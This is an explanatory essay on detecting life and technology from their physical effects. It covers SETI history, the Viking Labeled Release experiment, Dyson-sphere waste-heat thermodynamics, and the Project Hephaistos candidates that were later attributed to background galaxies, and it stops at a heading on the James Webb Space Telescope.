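# Detecting intelligence by its physical effects without assuming its form

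## What it means to detect life, technology or agency by its effects

Agnostic detection is the attempt to establish, from physical effects alone, that life, technology or a goal-seeking system is present or once was. A test is agnostic if it does not assume a particular chemistry, body or set of motives in what it looks for. Astronomers try such tests on stars and galaxies, planetary scientists on soils and atmospheres, and some computer scientists on software. A measurable effect that is evidence of past or present life is called a biosignature, and one that is evidence of past or present technology is called a technosignature.

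### Messages and by-products

The modern search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) began with a proposal to listen for a message. In *Searching for Interstellar Communications*, the physicists Cocconi and Morrison (1959) supposed that an old civilization near some Sun-like star had long expected science to develop near the Sun, and had set up a channel for the newcomers to find. They reasoned that the channel would use electromagnetic waves, because only these cross the galaxy without spreading out in direction and arrival time. It would use the radio band, because planetary atmospheres may absorb much of the rest of the spectrum. Its frequency would be near 1,420 megahertz, the line of neutral hydrogen, which anyone who does radio astronomy would know. The signal would probably come in pulses on a scale of about a second, and it might contain a run of small prime numbers to prove that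 it was artificial.

Each step is reasonable, but most depend on what the senders want. They must want contact, expect listeners here, pick the frequency a listener would guess, and keep transmitting for a very long time.

A year later the physicist Freeman Dyson (1960), in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, proposed looking for waste heat, which a civilization would emit whether or not it meant to be detected. A civilization that uses energy on a large scale must shed it as heat, so one that captured most of its star's light would turn that light into far-infrared radiation. Dyson pictured a species whose population and industry grow by 1 percent a year. After some 3,000 years the total has multiplied a trillionfold, and growth is limited by the matter and energy available in the species' whole planetary system. The species could take apart a planet with the mass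 of Jupiter and spread the material around its star in a shell two or three metres thick. Astronomers would then see a dark object about the size of Earth's orbit, at 200 to 300 kelvin, radiating at wavelengths near 10 microns. Earth's atmosphere is transparent at those wavelengths, so existing telescopes could begin the search.

Dyson dropped the assumption that a detectable civilization wants to communicate, but he kept others. He assumed that the shell's builders multiply to the limit of their resources, and that the shell is at roughly room temperature because they live on it. The Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković pointed out the importance of that temperature in *Macroengineering in the Galactic Context* (2006). A computer must use at least kT ln 2 of energy per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. A civilization of machines might therefore prefer a shell at 50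 kelvin, where this minimum is a sixth of its value at 300 kelvin. Astronomers searching for 300-kelvin objects would then be looking at the wrong wavelengths.

Ćirković still thought Dyson's strategy was much better, and suggested calling it "Dysonian". A conversation needs two willing parties, and nobody knows whether other civilizations are willing. Both must also be at a similar stage at the same time. That is unlikely given estimates by Charles Lineweaver and colleagues, cited by Ćirković, that Earth-like planets elsewhere in the galaxy are on average 1.8 billion years older than Earth. Artefacts, by contrast, can outlast their builders, as the pyramids did.

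The argument from durability does not depend on any view of alien psychology, and it seems to me stronger than the claim that searching for by-products is neutral about motives. When Ćirković compares the two approaches, he describes only the search for messages as prejudging alien behaviour, yet elsewhere in the chapter he supposes that advanced civilizations will want to optimize their computing. Searching for by-products requires fewer guesses about motives than listening for messages, but it still requires some.

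### How the vocabulary changed

In 2006 Ćirković wanted the Dysonian approach to be the mainstay of SETI. In *Dysonian Approach to SETI* (2011), Bradbury, Ćirković and Dvorsky proposed it only as a complement to radio searches. According to Centauri Dreams' *Rethinking SETI's Targets* (2012), their programme combined the search for artefacts with the study of post-biological intelligence, a wider range of targets and closer ties to astrobiology and computer science. It also gave up the hope of contact. An astronomer who found such an artefact could learn a good deal about its builders but not communicate with them, like an archaeologist excavating Mycenaean Greece.

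The term "technosignature" came from within radio SETI and stuck. Tarter (2007), in *The evolution of life in the Universe*, conceded that there is no acceptable definition of "intelligence" and proposed looking instead for technosignatures, meaning evidence of technology that modifies its environment in detectable ways. Such evidence would let us infer that technologists existed, at least at some time. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) credits her with coining the term and places both Dysonian SETI and the older search for signals under it. In slides for a National Academies committee, Tarter remarked that "the search precedes the decoding" and explicitly counted unintended consequences of technology as technosignatures.

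Her umbrella term is useful because it covers cases that fall between the two approaches. A radio telescope may pick up transmissions that nobody aimed at it, and the essay *Galactic-Scale Macro-engineering* classes this "leakage" with the orthodox searches even though it is a by-product. Tarter expects little from leakage because a civilization is likely to soon replace any transmitter it uses for its own purposes with a more efficient one. A deliberate beacon, by contrast, has to stay on until somebody evolves who can detect it.

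Biologists had a similar difficulty with the word "life". In 2018 a team under Sarah Stewart Johnson of Georgetown University won a five-year, $7 million NASA grant for a Laboratory for Agnostic Biosignatures. According to NASA's *"Agnostic Biosignatures," And the Path to Life as We Don't Know It* (2019), the team looks for molecules so complex that they are very unlikely to form without organisms, for elements and isotopes that accumulate in compartments apart from their surroundings (as they do in cells), and for electrochemical traces of energy transfer. Johnson said they were looking for "biohints" as much as biosignatures.

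### What went wrong with Labeled Release

Her caution makes sense after Viking. In 1976 NASA's two Viking landers carried three experiments to look for metabolism in Martian soil. The designers of one, Labeled Release, assumed that Martian microbes would take up simple organic compounds dissolved in water and give off carbon-bearing gas. The apparatus wetted a soil sample with a little dilute nutrient solution. *Clays and the Origin of Life* explains that the solution contained seven compounds labeled with radioactive carbon-14, so that radioactive gas above the soil would show that something had consumed at least one of them.

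Radioactive gas appeared, but not when the apparatus had first heated the soil to sterilizing temperatures, which is what one would expect if the heat had killed something. *What Is Life* calls this result, taken alone, a plausible indication of life. *Habitability on Early Mars and the Search for Biosignatures* holds that without other information, scientists would have read it as proof of life.

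But a gas chromatograph–mass spectrometer, an instrument that separates and identifies molecules, detected no organic material in the soil at the level of one part per billion, and life without any organic material is hard to imagine. In the Gas Exchange experiment, soil gave off a burst of oxygen on contact with water even after heating, which suggests a nonbiological reaction. Most scientists concluded that the soil contained strong oxidants, which could break down the nutrients and release the same gas without any organism. Later missions did find oxidants. *Catalytic/Protective Properties of Martian Minerals and Implications for Possible Origin of Life* gives perchlorate concentrations of 0.4 to 0.6 percent by weight at the Phoenix lander's site and 0.05 to 1.05 percent at the Curiosity rover's.

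Reactive soil could mimic the assumed metabolism, so a positive result was ambiguous. A negative result would not have meant much either because, as Tarter notes, Viking would have missed metabolisms based on iron, sulfur or hydrogen. The heating step helped less than it may seem to, because an oxidant that breaks down when hot would also stop reacting.

Some scientists dispute the standard verdict. Benner, Schulze-Makuch and colleagues (2026), in *Viking Mars, Now 50 Years Old, Still Needs a Scientific Analysis*, call for a debate that they consider half a century overdue. In a copy of the paper, Benner (2025) argues that perchlorate destroys organic matter in ways that might have produced the spectrometer's result, so it was a mistake to infer "no life" from "no organics detected". If that is right, the strongest evidence against life on Mars also rested on the unexamined assumption that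 organic molecules would survive the measurement. This would not show that Labeled Release found life, because oxidants could still explain its positive result.

### An observable, a baseline, a departure and confounders

Every method of this kind has the same four parts: an observable, which is the quantity being measured; a baseline, which is a model of what nature would produce with no life, technology or agent present; a measured departure of the observable from that baseline; and a list of confounders, which are processes without life or technology that produce the same sign. The table shows these parts for Dyson's proposal, Labeled Release and an atmospheric biosignature that Tarter discusses.

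| Search | Observable | Baseline | Departure | Confounders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyson's infrared search | Radiation near 10 microns | The star's natural emission | Anomalously strong infrared | Warm dust around stars |
| Labeled Release | Radioactive gas above wetted soil | Lifeless soil, with a heated sample as control | Gas from unheated soil only | Oxidants in the soil |
| Oxygen together with methane | Amounts of the two gases | A mixture at chemical equilibrium | On Earth, more than 30 orders of magnitude | Non-living sources of either gas |

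Researchers often learn which natural objects can produce the effect they are searching for only after they have looked. When the IRAS satellite mapped the infrared sky in 1983, it recorded about a million sources, which Dyson called a big surprise. Many candidates for artificial objects turned out to be young stars in clouds of warm dust. Dyson, quoted by the science site OpenMind, concluded that the search failed because natural infrared sources are so abundant.

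The baseline is usually the weakest part. The astrobiologist Sean McMahon told National Geographic, for *Here's where NASA is looking for alien life in our solar system*, that "most of the time, we don't know what's in the baseline". In NASA's account, Giada Arney, who studies exoplanet atmospheres at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, says her colleagues usually try to explain an odd mixture of gases with chemistry, physics, geology and photochemistry, and turn to biology only if all of these fail. This sensible procedure eliminates only the explanations that somebody has thought of. For an unfamiliar planet, that list is bound to be short at first, so a departure from the baseline may only reflect a gap in our knowledge of planetary chemistry.

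### The price of dropping assumptions

The microbiologist Karen Lloyd (2024), in *Agnostic indicators of life and how to find them in the universe*, describes a trade-off between agnosticism and specificity, which makes it hard to avoid Viking's trouble simply by assuming less. A test for DNA, for proteins built from the familiar amino acids or for chlorophyll is specific, but life elsewhere may have none of them. Assumptions about time can also be parochial, she notes, because people expect metabolism to run at a speed they can observe. A more agnostic test could look for anything that replicates itself or speeds up the destruction of potential energy. But it would also pick up a self-replicating crystal, which has many of the attributes of life, and a good deal of ordinary chemistry.

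Removing a requirement from a test for life can only enlarge the set of things that pass. Some of the additions may be unfamiliar life, but others will be crystals, flames and odd minerals, and nobody knows the proportions in advance. A different measurement, or a better model of the nonliving baseline, can avoid this trade-off by excluding crystals without excluding strange organisms.

Lloyd adds a third requirement, that what is described must be measurable in practice. Physicists can describe life in terms that are both agnostic and fairly specific, for example as a hierarchical, information-rich system that maintains itself far from equilibrium. But Lloyd asks, "How do you measure this with a gas chromatograph?"

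Lloyd herself suggests looking for patterns in data that instruments already collect. At natural springs in Costa Rica, she and her colleagues grouped microbes whose abundances rose and fell together, then compared the groups with the water's chemistry. The correlations distinguished deep underground organisms from those that rain had washed in from the soil. Similar correlations between genes showed which ones work together in a metabolic pathway, with no pathway assumed beforehand. Lloyd offers this as an analogy, and it can't be more than that yet, because using gene sequences as the raw data presupposes the chemistry of life on Earth.

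### Life, selection, optimization, agency and intelligence

What a test should exclude also depends on what it is meant to find. Writers on the subject often treat five things as one, though they can occur separately.

Life has no universally accepted definition. *Life as We Don't Know It* (Grefenstette, Chou and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual working one, "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". This definition allows any chemistry but excludes digital organisms because they aren't chemical systems. The paper also cites a more abstract proposal by Stuart Bartlett and Michael Wong with four criteria: autocatalysis (the system promotes its own production), dissipation (it uses up available energy), learning, and homeostasis (it keeps its internal state steady).

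Selection requires much less, only that some variants persist or multiply more than others. Grefenstette and colleagues describe molecules on the early Earth that had to persist through a fluctuating environment, and this selection was under way before anything one would call alive existed.

Optimization means steering outcomes into a small set that ranks high on some ordering, whether or not a mind does it. Both natural selection and engineers can optimize. Agency is narrower because an agent selects its actions for their effects and would act differently if those effects changed. Natural selection optimized the eye, but the mutations behind it did not occur because they would improve sight. A bird that stops visiting a feeder once the food runs out comes much closer to being an agent.

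Intelligence is the hardest of the five to define, so Tarter searched for technology instead. This approach can miss intelligent life and can also mistake other things for it. Ćirković mentions dolphins and whales, which are quite intelligent but have built nothing that an astronomer could detect from another star. He also cites the palaeontologist David Raup, who argued that non-conscious sources might produce signals that SETI researchers would mistake for the work of minds.

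No single method detects all five. Labeled Release tested for one kind of metabolism, and therefore for one part of life. Measures of molecular complexity, such as the count of joining steps in assembly theory, bear most directly on selection, and inferring life from selection takes further argument. Waste heat on the scale Dyson imagined would point to technology, but it would not show whether the builders were organisms or machines, or whether any of them were left. Tarter doubts that the gases in a planet's atmosphere could by themselves distinguish "alien microbes or mathematicians". A measure of optimization can show that outcomes are improbably good by some standard without identifying the cause. Agency is even harder to establish at a distance, because its definition depends on what the system would do if the effects of its actions changed. An experimenter can change those effects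 for an animal or a computer program and observe the response, but an astronomer can't do this to a galaxy and has to hope that conditions have already varied naturally in some informative way.

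## Why technology must give off heat

A civilization that uses energy must get rid of it afterwards, whether or not it transmits signals. Waste heat is the low-temperature radiation that must leave any system that uses energy steadily.

The term "waste heat" is misleading because efficient technology gives it off too. *Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies* (Wright, 2014) gives the example of a drive to the supermarket. Petrol accelerates the car, and on arrival the brakes turn the energy of motion into heat, which eventually leaves as infrared radiation. The energy still exists but can no longer move the car. Regenerative brakes would recover some of it, but the second law of thermodynamics limits how much. Heat Q released at temperature T carries away entropy Q/T, so each joule carries more entropy when released at a lower temperature. With the same energy supply, a very efficient civilization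 would give off as much heat as a wasteful one, but at a lower temperature.

### Three places for the energy to go

Dyson's argument starts with a civilization that intercepts a large share of its star's light. Because energy is conserved, the civilization must store the energy it collects, send it away in a low-entropy form such as a radio beam, or release it as heat.

Any store of a star's energy would fill up quickly. Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, points out that chemical bonds hold about one electronvolt per atom. Wright, Griffith and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II*, put the chemical energy of all the Sun's planets at roughly 10³⁶ joules, which the Sun emits in under a century. The planets' orbital energy is even smaller. A structure that kept the energy it collected would soon break apart. About 70 years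 of sunlight would be enough for a swarm of collectors with Jupiter's mass, orbiting at Earth's distance, to escape from the Sun.

Beaming is harder to rule out. A laser or radio beam carries away energy with almost no entropy, but starlight arrives with some entropy, which must also leave. The share of the energy that can leave as work is at most the Carnot efficiency, η = 1 − T_waste/T\*, where T\* is the temperature of the starlight and T_waste that of the radiators. For starlight at 5,800 kelvin and radiators at 290 kelvin, this is 95 percent, so at least 5 percent must leave as heat. A shell that beams away energy also runs colder. By the formula in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (Wright, 2023), a shell at Earth's distance that beamed out as much energy as physics allows would be about 160 kelvin and still radiate about 3 percent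 of the sunlight as heat.

Garrett concludes that neither storage nor beaming can absorb a star's output indefinitely. For beaming, the second law guarantees only that those last few percent become heat. Whether the rest does too depends on how the energy is used. On Earth, transport, metabolism and computing all turn energy into heat where it is used, and Wright and Griffith's team expect the same elsewhere. If they are right, nearly all the starlight that a technology collects is re-emitted as infrared.

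### The energy balance

Astronomers grade energy supplies on a scale that Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. A Type I civilization commands about as much power as humanity does, a Type II all the output of its star (about 4 × 10²⁶ watts), and a Type III all the starlight of its galaxy (about 4 × 10³⁷ watts). Carl Sagan later filled the gaps with a formula, K = log₁₀(P / 1 megawatt) / 10, where P is the power supply. It puts humanity at about 0.7 and a civilization using the whole Sun at about 2.1. (Wright and colleagues print the unit as 10 megawatts, but their own examples work only with 1.)

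The scale ranks energy supplies but does not specify what astronomers should measure, so the same team devised AGENT, a scheme for tracking energy flows that is named after its symbols. It expresses each flow as a fraction of the available starlight. Depending on how far the civilization extends, that is the light striking a planet, the output of a star or the output of a galaxy.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for humanity |
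|---|---|---|
| α | Starlight that technology intercepts (the covering fraction) | About 10⁻⁷, from solar panels |
| ε | Power from every other source, such as fuel | About 10⁻⁴ |
| γ | Power leaving as thermal radiation | About 10⁻⁴ |
| ν′ | Power leaving in any other form, such as radio or neutrinos | Negligible |
| T_waste | Temperature of the thermal radiation | About 285 kelvin |

In a steady state, income equals outgoings:

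α + ε = γ + ν′

In *The G Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) add a prime to ν′ to distinguish it from ν, the symbol for frequency. If starlight is the only energy source and heat the only outlet, ε and ν′ are zero and α = γ. Wright and Griffith's team estimate that α and γ are both about 0.05 for all life on Earth.

The balance separates the dimming of starlight from the emission of waste heat, which people often conflate. Suppose a civilization feeds one Jupiter mass into a spinning black hole over five billion years and extracts 40 percent of the infalling mass-energy. This would supply roughly the Sun's output, so ε ≈ 1. If the civilization blocked no starlight, its star would look normal in visible light, but the system would also emit a full star's output as infrared heat. A search for infrared excess measures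 γ, whatever the source of the power, and a search for dimmed stars measures α.

### How hot a structure at Earth's distance would be

*Dyson Spheres* (Wright, 2020) uses the term "Dyson sphere" for any collection of artificial material around a star, whatever its shape or purpose, if the material gives off significant waste heat. Researchers now usually model it as a swarm of satellites, because a rigid shell would be unstable. A complete shell is still a useful limiting case because its temperature is easy to calculate.

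A surface of area A at temperature T radiates a power of AσT⁴, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. In a steady state the power leaving the outside of the shell equals the power leaving the star. If the star has radius R\* and the shell has radius R, then

4πR²σT⁴ = 4πR\*²σT\*⁴, which gives T = T\* √(R\*/R).

The Sun has a surface temperature of 5,772 kelvin and a radius of 696,000 kilometres. At 1 astronomical unit (au), the distance from the Earth to the Sun, the shell around it would be at 394 kelvin, hotter than boiling water. The inner face radiates too, but its light hits the star or another part of the shell and does not escape.

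A small sphere at the same distance can cool in every direction. If its radius is s, it catches sunlight over its cross-section, πs², and radiates from its whole surface, 4πs². With L for the Sun's luminosity, the balance is

(L/4πR²) πs² = 4πs²σT⁴, which gives T = (L/16πσR²)^¼.

A black sphere at Earth's distance from the Sun has an equilibrium temperature of 278 kelvin, regardless of its size. For each unit of sunlight absorbed, it has four times the radiating area of a flat panel that faces the Sun and radiates only from that side, so its temperature is lower by a factor of √2. A panel that radiates from both sides has a temperature between the two.

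| Object at 1 au | Radiating area per unit of absorbing area | Temperature | Peak wavelength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete shell, radiating outward | 1 | 394 K | 7.4 microns |
| Flat panel, radiating from both faces | 2 | 331 K | 8.8 microns |
| Small sphere | 4 | 278 K | 10.4 microns |

Wien's law gives the peak wavelength in microns as 2,898 divided by the temperature in kelvin. The 2014 AGENT paper uses about 250 kelvin in one passage and 290 in another for a complete sphere at 1 au. These temperatures fit a planet better than a closed shell, which would need a radius of 2 au to cool to 278 kelvin.

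Structures at the same distance from their stars are colder around fainter stars. In *Dyson spheres on H–R diagram*, Amiri (2026) calculates that a complete sphere half an au from a red dwarf would have a temperature of 157 kelvin, while one at the same distance from a white dwarf with a surface temperature of 5,000 kelvin would be at 53 kelvin.

### What a 10 percent swarm does to the spectrum

Consider a swarm of small bodies at 1 au that intercepts a tenth of the Sun's light, so that α = γ = 0.1. Compared with the bare star, the brightness of the system at wavelength λ is

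(1 − α) + γ (T\*/T_waste)⁴ B_λ(T_waste) / B_λ(T\*),

where B_λ is the brightness of a perfect radiator at that wavelength. The first term is the starlight that gets through, and the second is the heat.

With the swarm at 278 kelvin and the Sun treated as a perfect radiator, the system is 10 percent dimmer than the bare star both in visible light and at 3 microns. By 5 microns the swarm's heat more than makes up for the loss, and the system is about 1.3 times as bright as the bare star. It is 31 times as bright at 10 microns and about 200 times as bright at 20 microns. The total power is unchanged, but the swarm has moved a tenth of it to wavelengths at which the star emits very little.

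This is why Dyson's followers look for added infrared more often than for missing starlight. To notice a 10 percent dimming, an astronomer must know the star's distance and true brightness well, and the swarm might not cross our line of sight to dim the star at all. A thirtyfold infrared excess is easy to notice, though warm dust can produce one too.

### The case for cold

In these calculations, the temperature depends on the distance to the star, which the builders choose. Astronomers disagree about what distance builders would choose, and the answer determines which telescopes to use.

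The case for cold structures depends on Landauer's bound, which led Ćirković to suggest shells at 50 kelvin. Rolf Landauer derived the bound in 1961. Erasing a bit creates at least k ln 2 of entropy, which has to leave as heat, so each erasure at temperature T gives off at least kT ln 2 of energy. This minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin and 9.6 × 10⁻²³ joules at 10 kelvin, so a computer running at the bound could erase thirty times as many bits per joule at the lower temperature. Reversible computing might avoid the limit because it doesn't erase bits, but such a machine would still make errors, and Wright notes that clearing them would generate entropy at the same rate per bit.

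Garrett goes further than Ćirković and predicts a new class of object, the Slysh halo, named after V. I. Slysh, who proposed looking for cold Dyson spheres in 1985. A Slysh halo is a sparse swarm of computers in the outer reaches of a planetary system, where the ambient temperature is about 5 to 28 kelvin. Around the Sun, this zone would extend from about 100 to 3,000 au. Refrigerating a computer below the temperature of its surroundings takes work, but at those distances the surroundings are already cold. Some materials also become superconducting there without cooling equipment, as niobium does beyond about 900 au.

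The computers would not need enormous extra collectors at 550 au, even though sunlight there provides only about 0.005 watts per square metre, because the same sunlight sets the ambient temperature. A panel that absorbs sunlight on one face and radiates from both is already the right size to radiate away the energy it collects.

A cold halo would not necessarily be faint. At a fixed power, a colder radiator has to be larger, and it emits the same energy at longer wavelengths. Garrett calculates that a halo at 10 kelvin would be fourteen times as bright at 345 gigahertz, in the submillimetre band, as one of the same power at 30 kelvin. Searches at wavelengths near 10 microns would miss both halos.

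### The case for warm

Wright's 2023 analysis uses the same physics and arrives at warm structures. For a complete shell that does nothing but compute, he finds a maximum rate of

r = (4/3) × L / (kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T\*)

bit operations per second. The last factor is the Carnot efficiency. The 4/3 appears because thermal radiation carries a third more entropy than the simple ratio of energy to temperature would suggest. The rate rises as T falls, so if material cost nothing, the largest and coldest shell would be best.

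A radiator that sheds a fixed power needs an area proportional to 1/T⁴. Cooling a complete shell from 300 to 10 kelvin multiplies its computing rate by about thirty and its area by 810,000. If mass grows in step with area, the computing rate grows only as the fourth root of the mass, so doubling the mass increases the rate by about 20 percent. Cooling helps other kinds of work even less, because their efficiency can't exceed 100 percent. It is already 95 percent at 290 kelvin, and cooling to 29 kelvin would raise it only to 99.5 percent while requiring ten thousand times the area.

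A civilization with little material should build close to its star. Wright finds that a single satellite doing mechanical work does best at about 1.6 times the star's radius, or in practice as close as it can get without melting. Spreading outward helps only once the swarm of satellites blocks most of the starlight. He therefore expects waste heat in the mid- or near-infrared, and possibly in visible light. His analysis is also an argument against the "Matrioshka brain", a set of nested shells in which each computes with the heat of the one inside it, because at Landauer's limit the outermost shell alone could do the same calculations.

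### Which resource runs out first

Wright and Garrett agree on the equations but differ over which resource is scarce. Wright's hot structures maximize computation per kilogram, while Garrett's cold ones maximize it per joule. Garrett accepts Wright's scaling but argues that mass need not be the limit, because a halo could be made of film weighing 5 grams per square metre, close to the weight of present-day solar sails. At 12 kelvin, a halo detectable from 10 parsecs (33 light-years) would weigh 1.5 × 10²⁰ kilograms, about a fifth of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres. Small icy bodies in the outer system could supply that much material.

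This shows that the halo is feasible, but not that anyone would put the film there. A halo of that size around a Sun-like star would intercept only about two ten-millionths of the starlight, so its owners would have plenty of energy to spare. The light falling on a film at temperature T is proportional to T⁴, and the number of erasures per joule is proportional to 1/T, so the computing done by a given area of film rises as T³. If the owners moved the film from the 12-kelvin zone to 1 au, it could do about 12,000 times as much computing per second at Landauer's limit. Staying in the cold would make sense only if they had another reason to be there, such as a need for superconductors or a finite store of fuel.

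Garrett's reasoning is more persuasive for a civilization that already captures nearly all its star's light and can improve only by using it better. Around the Sun, complete capture at 12 kelvin would take 0.4 Jupiter masses of film. Around a faint red dwarf of type M5, it would take a fifth of an Earth mass, and such stars last about a hundred times as long as the Sun. Garrett also argues that cold haloes are worth searching for even if they are unlikely, because astronomers have searched the warm end of the range far more thoroughly and archives of submillimetre observations already exist.

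If computation per joule is all that matters, though, a civilization may do better to wait for colder surroundings than to compute at 10 kelvin today. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Ćirković suggested in 2016 that advanced civilizations might be aestivating, as some animals do when they lie dormant through a hot summer. The microwave background left over from the Big Bang is now at 2.7 kelvin and keeps cooling as the universe expands. A civilization that saved its energy for a later era could erase more bits per joule, so we should expect it to do little now.

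Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel disputed this in 2019. In Garrett's summary, they replied that the universe already contains vast reservoirs far from maximum entropy, and that a civilization could export its computers' entropy into them. Computing now would then be no less efficient than computing later. The reply weakens the case for waiting, but it may also weaken the case for moving outward, because a civilization with such reservoirs at hand would have less need for a cold sky. Garrett answers the aestivation proposal differently, noting that even a dormant civilization needs machines for monitoring and maintenance. These would give off heat, but perhaps too little to detect from another star.

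### What the argument takes for granted

By Dyson's argument, a civilization gives off a detectable signal only if it uses a lot of energy. Humanity's energy supply adds only 0.01 percent to the heat the Earth receives from the Sun, and all the solar panels in Earth orbit block roughly 10⁻¹⁹ of the Sun's light. Dyson estimated that taking apart and rearranging a planet like Jupiter would take 800 years of the Sun's total output. Carrigan, in *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008), calls this a bootstrap problem, since the builders need much of the energy before they have the shell that would collect it. In 1966 Dyson declined to guess why anyone would try, and thought it enough that one technological society in a million might feel driven to, provided physics allowed it. That is a good reason to search, but finding nothing would be evidence only against heavy users of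 energy and would not show how many civilizations use less.

The argument also assumes thermodynamics as we know it. Wright and colleagues consider machines that shed their heat as neutrinos, and civilizations that draw energy from dark matter or dark energy and return their waste to the same place. If such methods were common, infrared searches would fail. In his 2014 essay, Wright defends the assumption by arguing that without conservation of energy we couldn't use physics to discuss advanced civilizations. This explains why astronomers adopt the assumption, but it doesn't guarantee that every civilization is bound by the physics we know.

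The balance α + ε = γ + ν′ holds only in a steady state. A civilization could store energy for a while by lifting planets to new orbits or charging enormous batteries, which would make it fainter in the infrared than the balance predicts. If it collected a star's whole output, it could store that energy in the planets' chemical and orbital energy for less than a century before it had to start radiating.

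## What searches for waste heat have found

No survey has yet found waste heat that astronomers attribute to technology. The most closely examined search is Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University in Sweden, which narrowed five million stars to seven candidates in 2024. By 2026, follow-up observations had traced the infrared emission of at least three of the seven to galaxies far behind the stars.

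### How five million stars became seven

The project's first paper, in 2022, set an upper limit on the share of stars with partial Dyson spheres but named no candidates. From more than 100 million stars, the team counted those whose infrared colours could come from a partial Dyson sphere, and treated all of them as possible Dyson spheres. In the most favourable case, the limit was about 1 star in 100,000. The true number could be zero, because dust and overlapping sources produce the same colours.

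In the second *Project Hephaistos* paper, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) looked for waste heat from swarms around individual stars. They combined visible-light brightnesses and distances from the European satellite Gaia, near-infrared data from the ground-based survey 2MASS, and measurements at 3.4, 4.6, 12 and 22 microns from NASA's satellite WISE. The measurements at 12 and 22 microns matter most because a swarm's heat would stand out at those wavelengths.

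| Filter | Stars left |
|---|---|
| In all three catalogues and within 300 parsecs (980 light-years) | About 5 million |
| Detected at both 12 and 22 microns | About 320,000 |
| Brightness fits a model of a star with a swarm | 11,243 |
| Outside any nebula, according to a neural network | 5,732 |
| No sign of youth, a companion star or an extended shape | 5,137 |
| Signal at least 3.5 times the noise at 12 and 22 microns | 368 |
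| Passed inspection by eye | 7 |

The third filter is the one that tests for a Dyson sphere. The team took 265 ordinary stars without infrared excess and calculated how bright each would look in every band with a swarm around it. Each modeled swarm re-emitted the light it absorbed as heat at a single temperature. Varying the covering fraction (α) from 0.1 to 0.9 and the temperature from 100 to 700 kelvin produced 220,745 models. A real star stayed in the sample if its typical deviation from the best-fitting model was at most 0.2 magnitudes, or about 20 percent in brightness.

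This test cannot separate technology from dust because, as Suazo and colleagues point out, the same equations describe a thin disc of warm dust around a star. The later filters therefore had to remove dusty stars by other signs. Young stars often have dusty discs, so the team rejected stars with the hydrogen emission that infalling gas produces, and stars whose brightness varied. The brightness filter could also reject a swarm with very large components, which would make its star flicker.

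Inspection showed that 328 of the 368 sources that passed every automatic test were blends, in which light from a neighbouring object had mixed with the star's. Another 29 had irregular shapes, and 4 lay in nebulae.

The seven survivors are all M dwarfs, the small red stars that make up most of the galaxy's population, at distances of 143 to 275 parsecs. Their fitted temperatures run from 100 to 275 kelvin and their covering fractions from 0.03 to 0.16. The team had refitted the finalists with a finer grid that allowed fractions below 0.1. Dust would have to be unusual to match these numbers, because the debris discs around mature stars, made of dust from colliding bodies, are typically colder than 100 kelvin and intercept less than 1 percent of the starlight. Suazo's team had no good natural explanation, but considered it premature to conclude that the heat came from Dyson spheres.

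### Radio sources and shifted positions

M dwarfs rarely emit steady radio waves that we can detect, so a radio source beside one may be a different object. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024), in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, checked the seven candidates against existing radio surveys and found sources about 4.9, 0.4 and 5.0 arcseconds from A, B and G, respectively. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) They proposed that dust-obscured galaxies lie almost directly behind these stars. In the hottest such galaxies, a feeding black hole heats the dust that hides it, so the galaxy is very faint in visible light but bright at 12 and 22 microns.

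The same group confirmed this for G in 2025. Sharper radio images showed an active galactic nucleus, the bright region around a black hole that is pulling in matter, more than 5 arcseconds from the star. Most of the 12- and 22-micron emission came from the nucleus.

G's case suggested a test for the other candidates. If a star and a galaxy merge into one spot in a WISE image, the centre of the spot lies closer to whichever is brighter. It should be on the star at 3.4 microns and move towards the galaxy at 12 microns. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) used Gaia's measurements to work out where each star was in 2010, when WISE observed it, and compared that position with the centre of the spot at each wavelength.

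For B, the centre lay 0.8 arcseconds from the star at 3.4 microns and 2.8 arcseconds away at 12 microns, where it almost coincided with the radio source. For C, the distance grew from 0.8 to 3.7 arcseconds. A deep near-infrared image of C shows a faint smudge, probably a galaxy, only 0.4 arcseconds from the 12-micron centre.

When Ren and colleagues made the same measurement on ordinary M dwarfs, the 12-micron centres of many were off by two arcseconds or more, so the shifts of B and C mean little by themselves. These two cases are strong because each shift points to a second object that another telescope had recorded independently.

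Suazo's team had measured similar shifts for B and C in 2024 and kept both stars as candidates. They compared the shifts with the measured positions of quasars, which scatter by about 5 arcseconds. This standard was lenient because a stronger signal gives a more precise position, and the quasars' 12-micron signals were only 3 to 5 times the noise, while those of B and C were 14 and 10 times the noise.

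The method gave weaker results for the others. The revised distance between A and its radio source is 1.3 arcseconds, too small to separate the two in the infrared images. E and F showed marginal signs of contamination, and D showed no clear sign.

### Ordinary stars

If the seven stars were young, discs left over from their formation could explain the heat. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) estimated the masses, radii and surface gravities of all seven in the third *Project Hephaistos* paper. A young star is still contracting, so its surface gravity is lower than that of a mature star of the same mass. The candidates looked like normal mature M dwarfs. The team also took new spectra of candidates A and D and three similar stars from outside the original seven, and found no signs of youth. One of the five had weak hydrogen emission, which the team attributed to ordinary stellar activity.

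These results count against young discs but don't distinguish a swarm from a background galaxy, since either would leave the star's visible spectrum looking normal. Gliese 581, an M dwarf that Korn and colleagues used for comparison, has a confirmed debris disc that intercepts about one ten-thousandth of its light, too little for WISE to detect. To explain the candidates, a debris disc would have to intercept at least 300 times as large a share of its star's light.

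### What the James Webb Space Telescope saw

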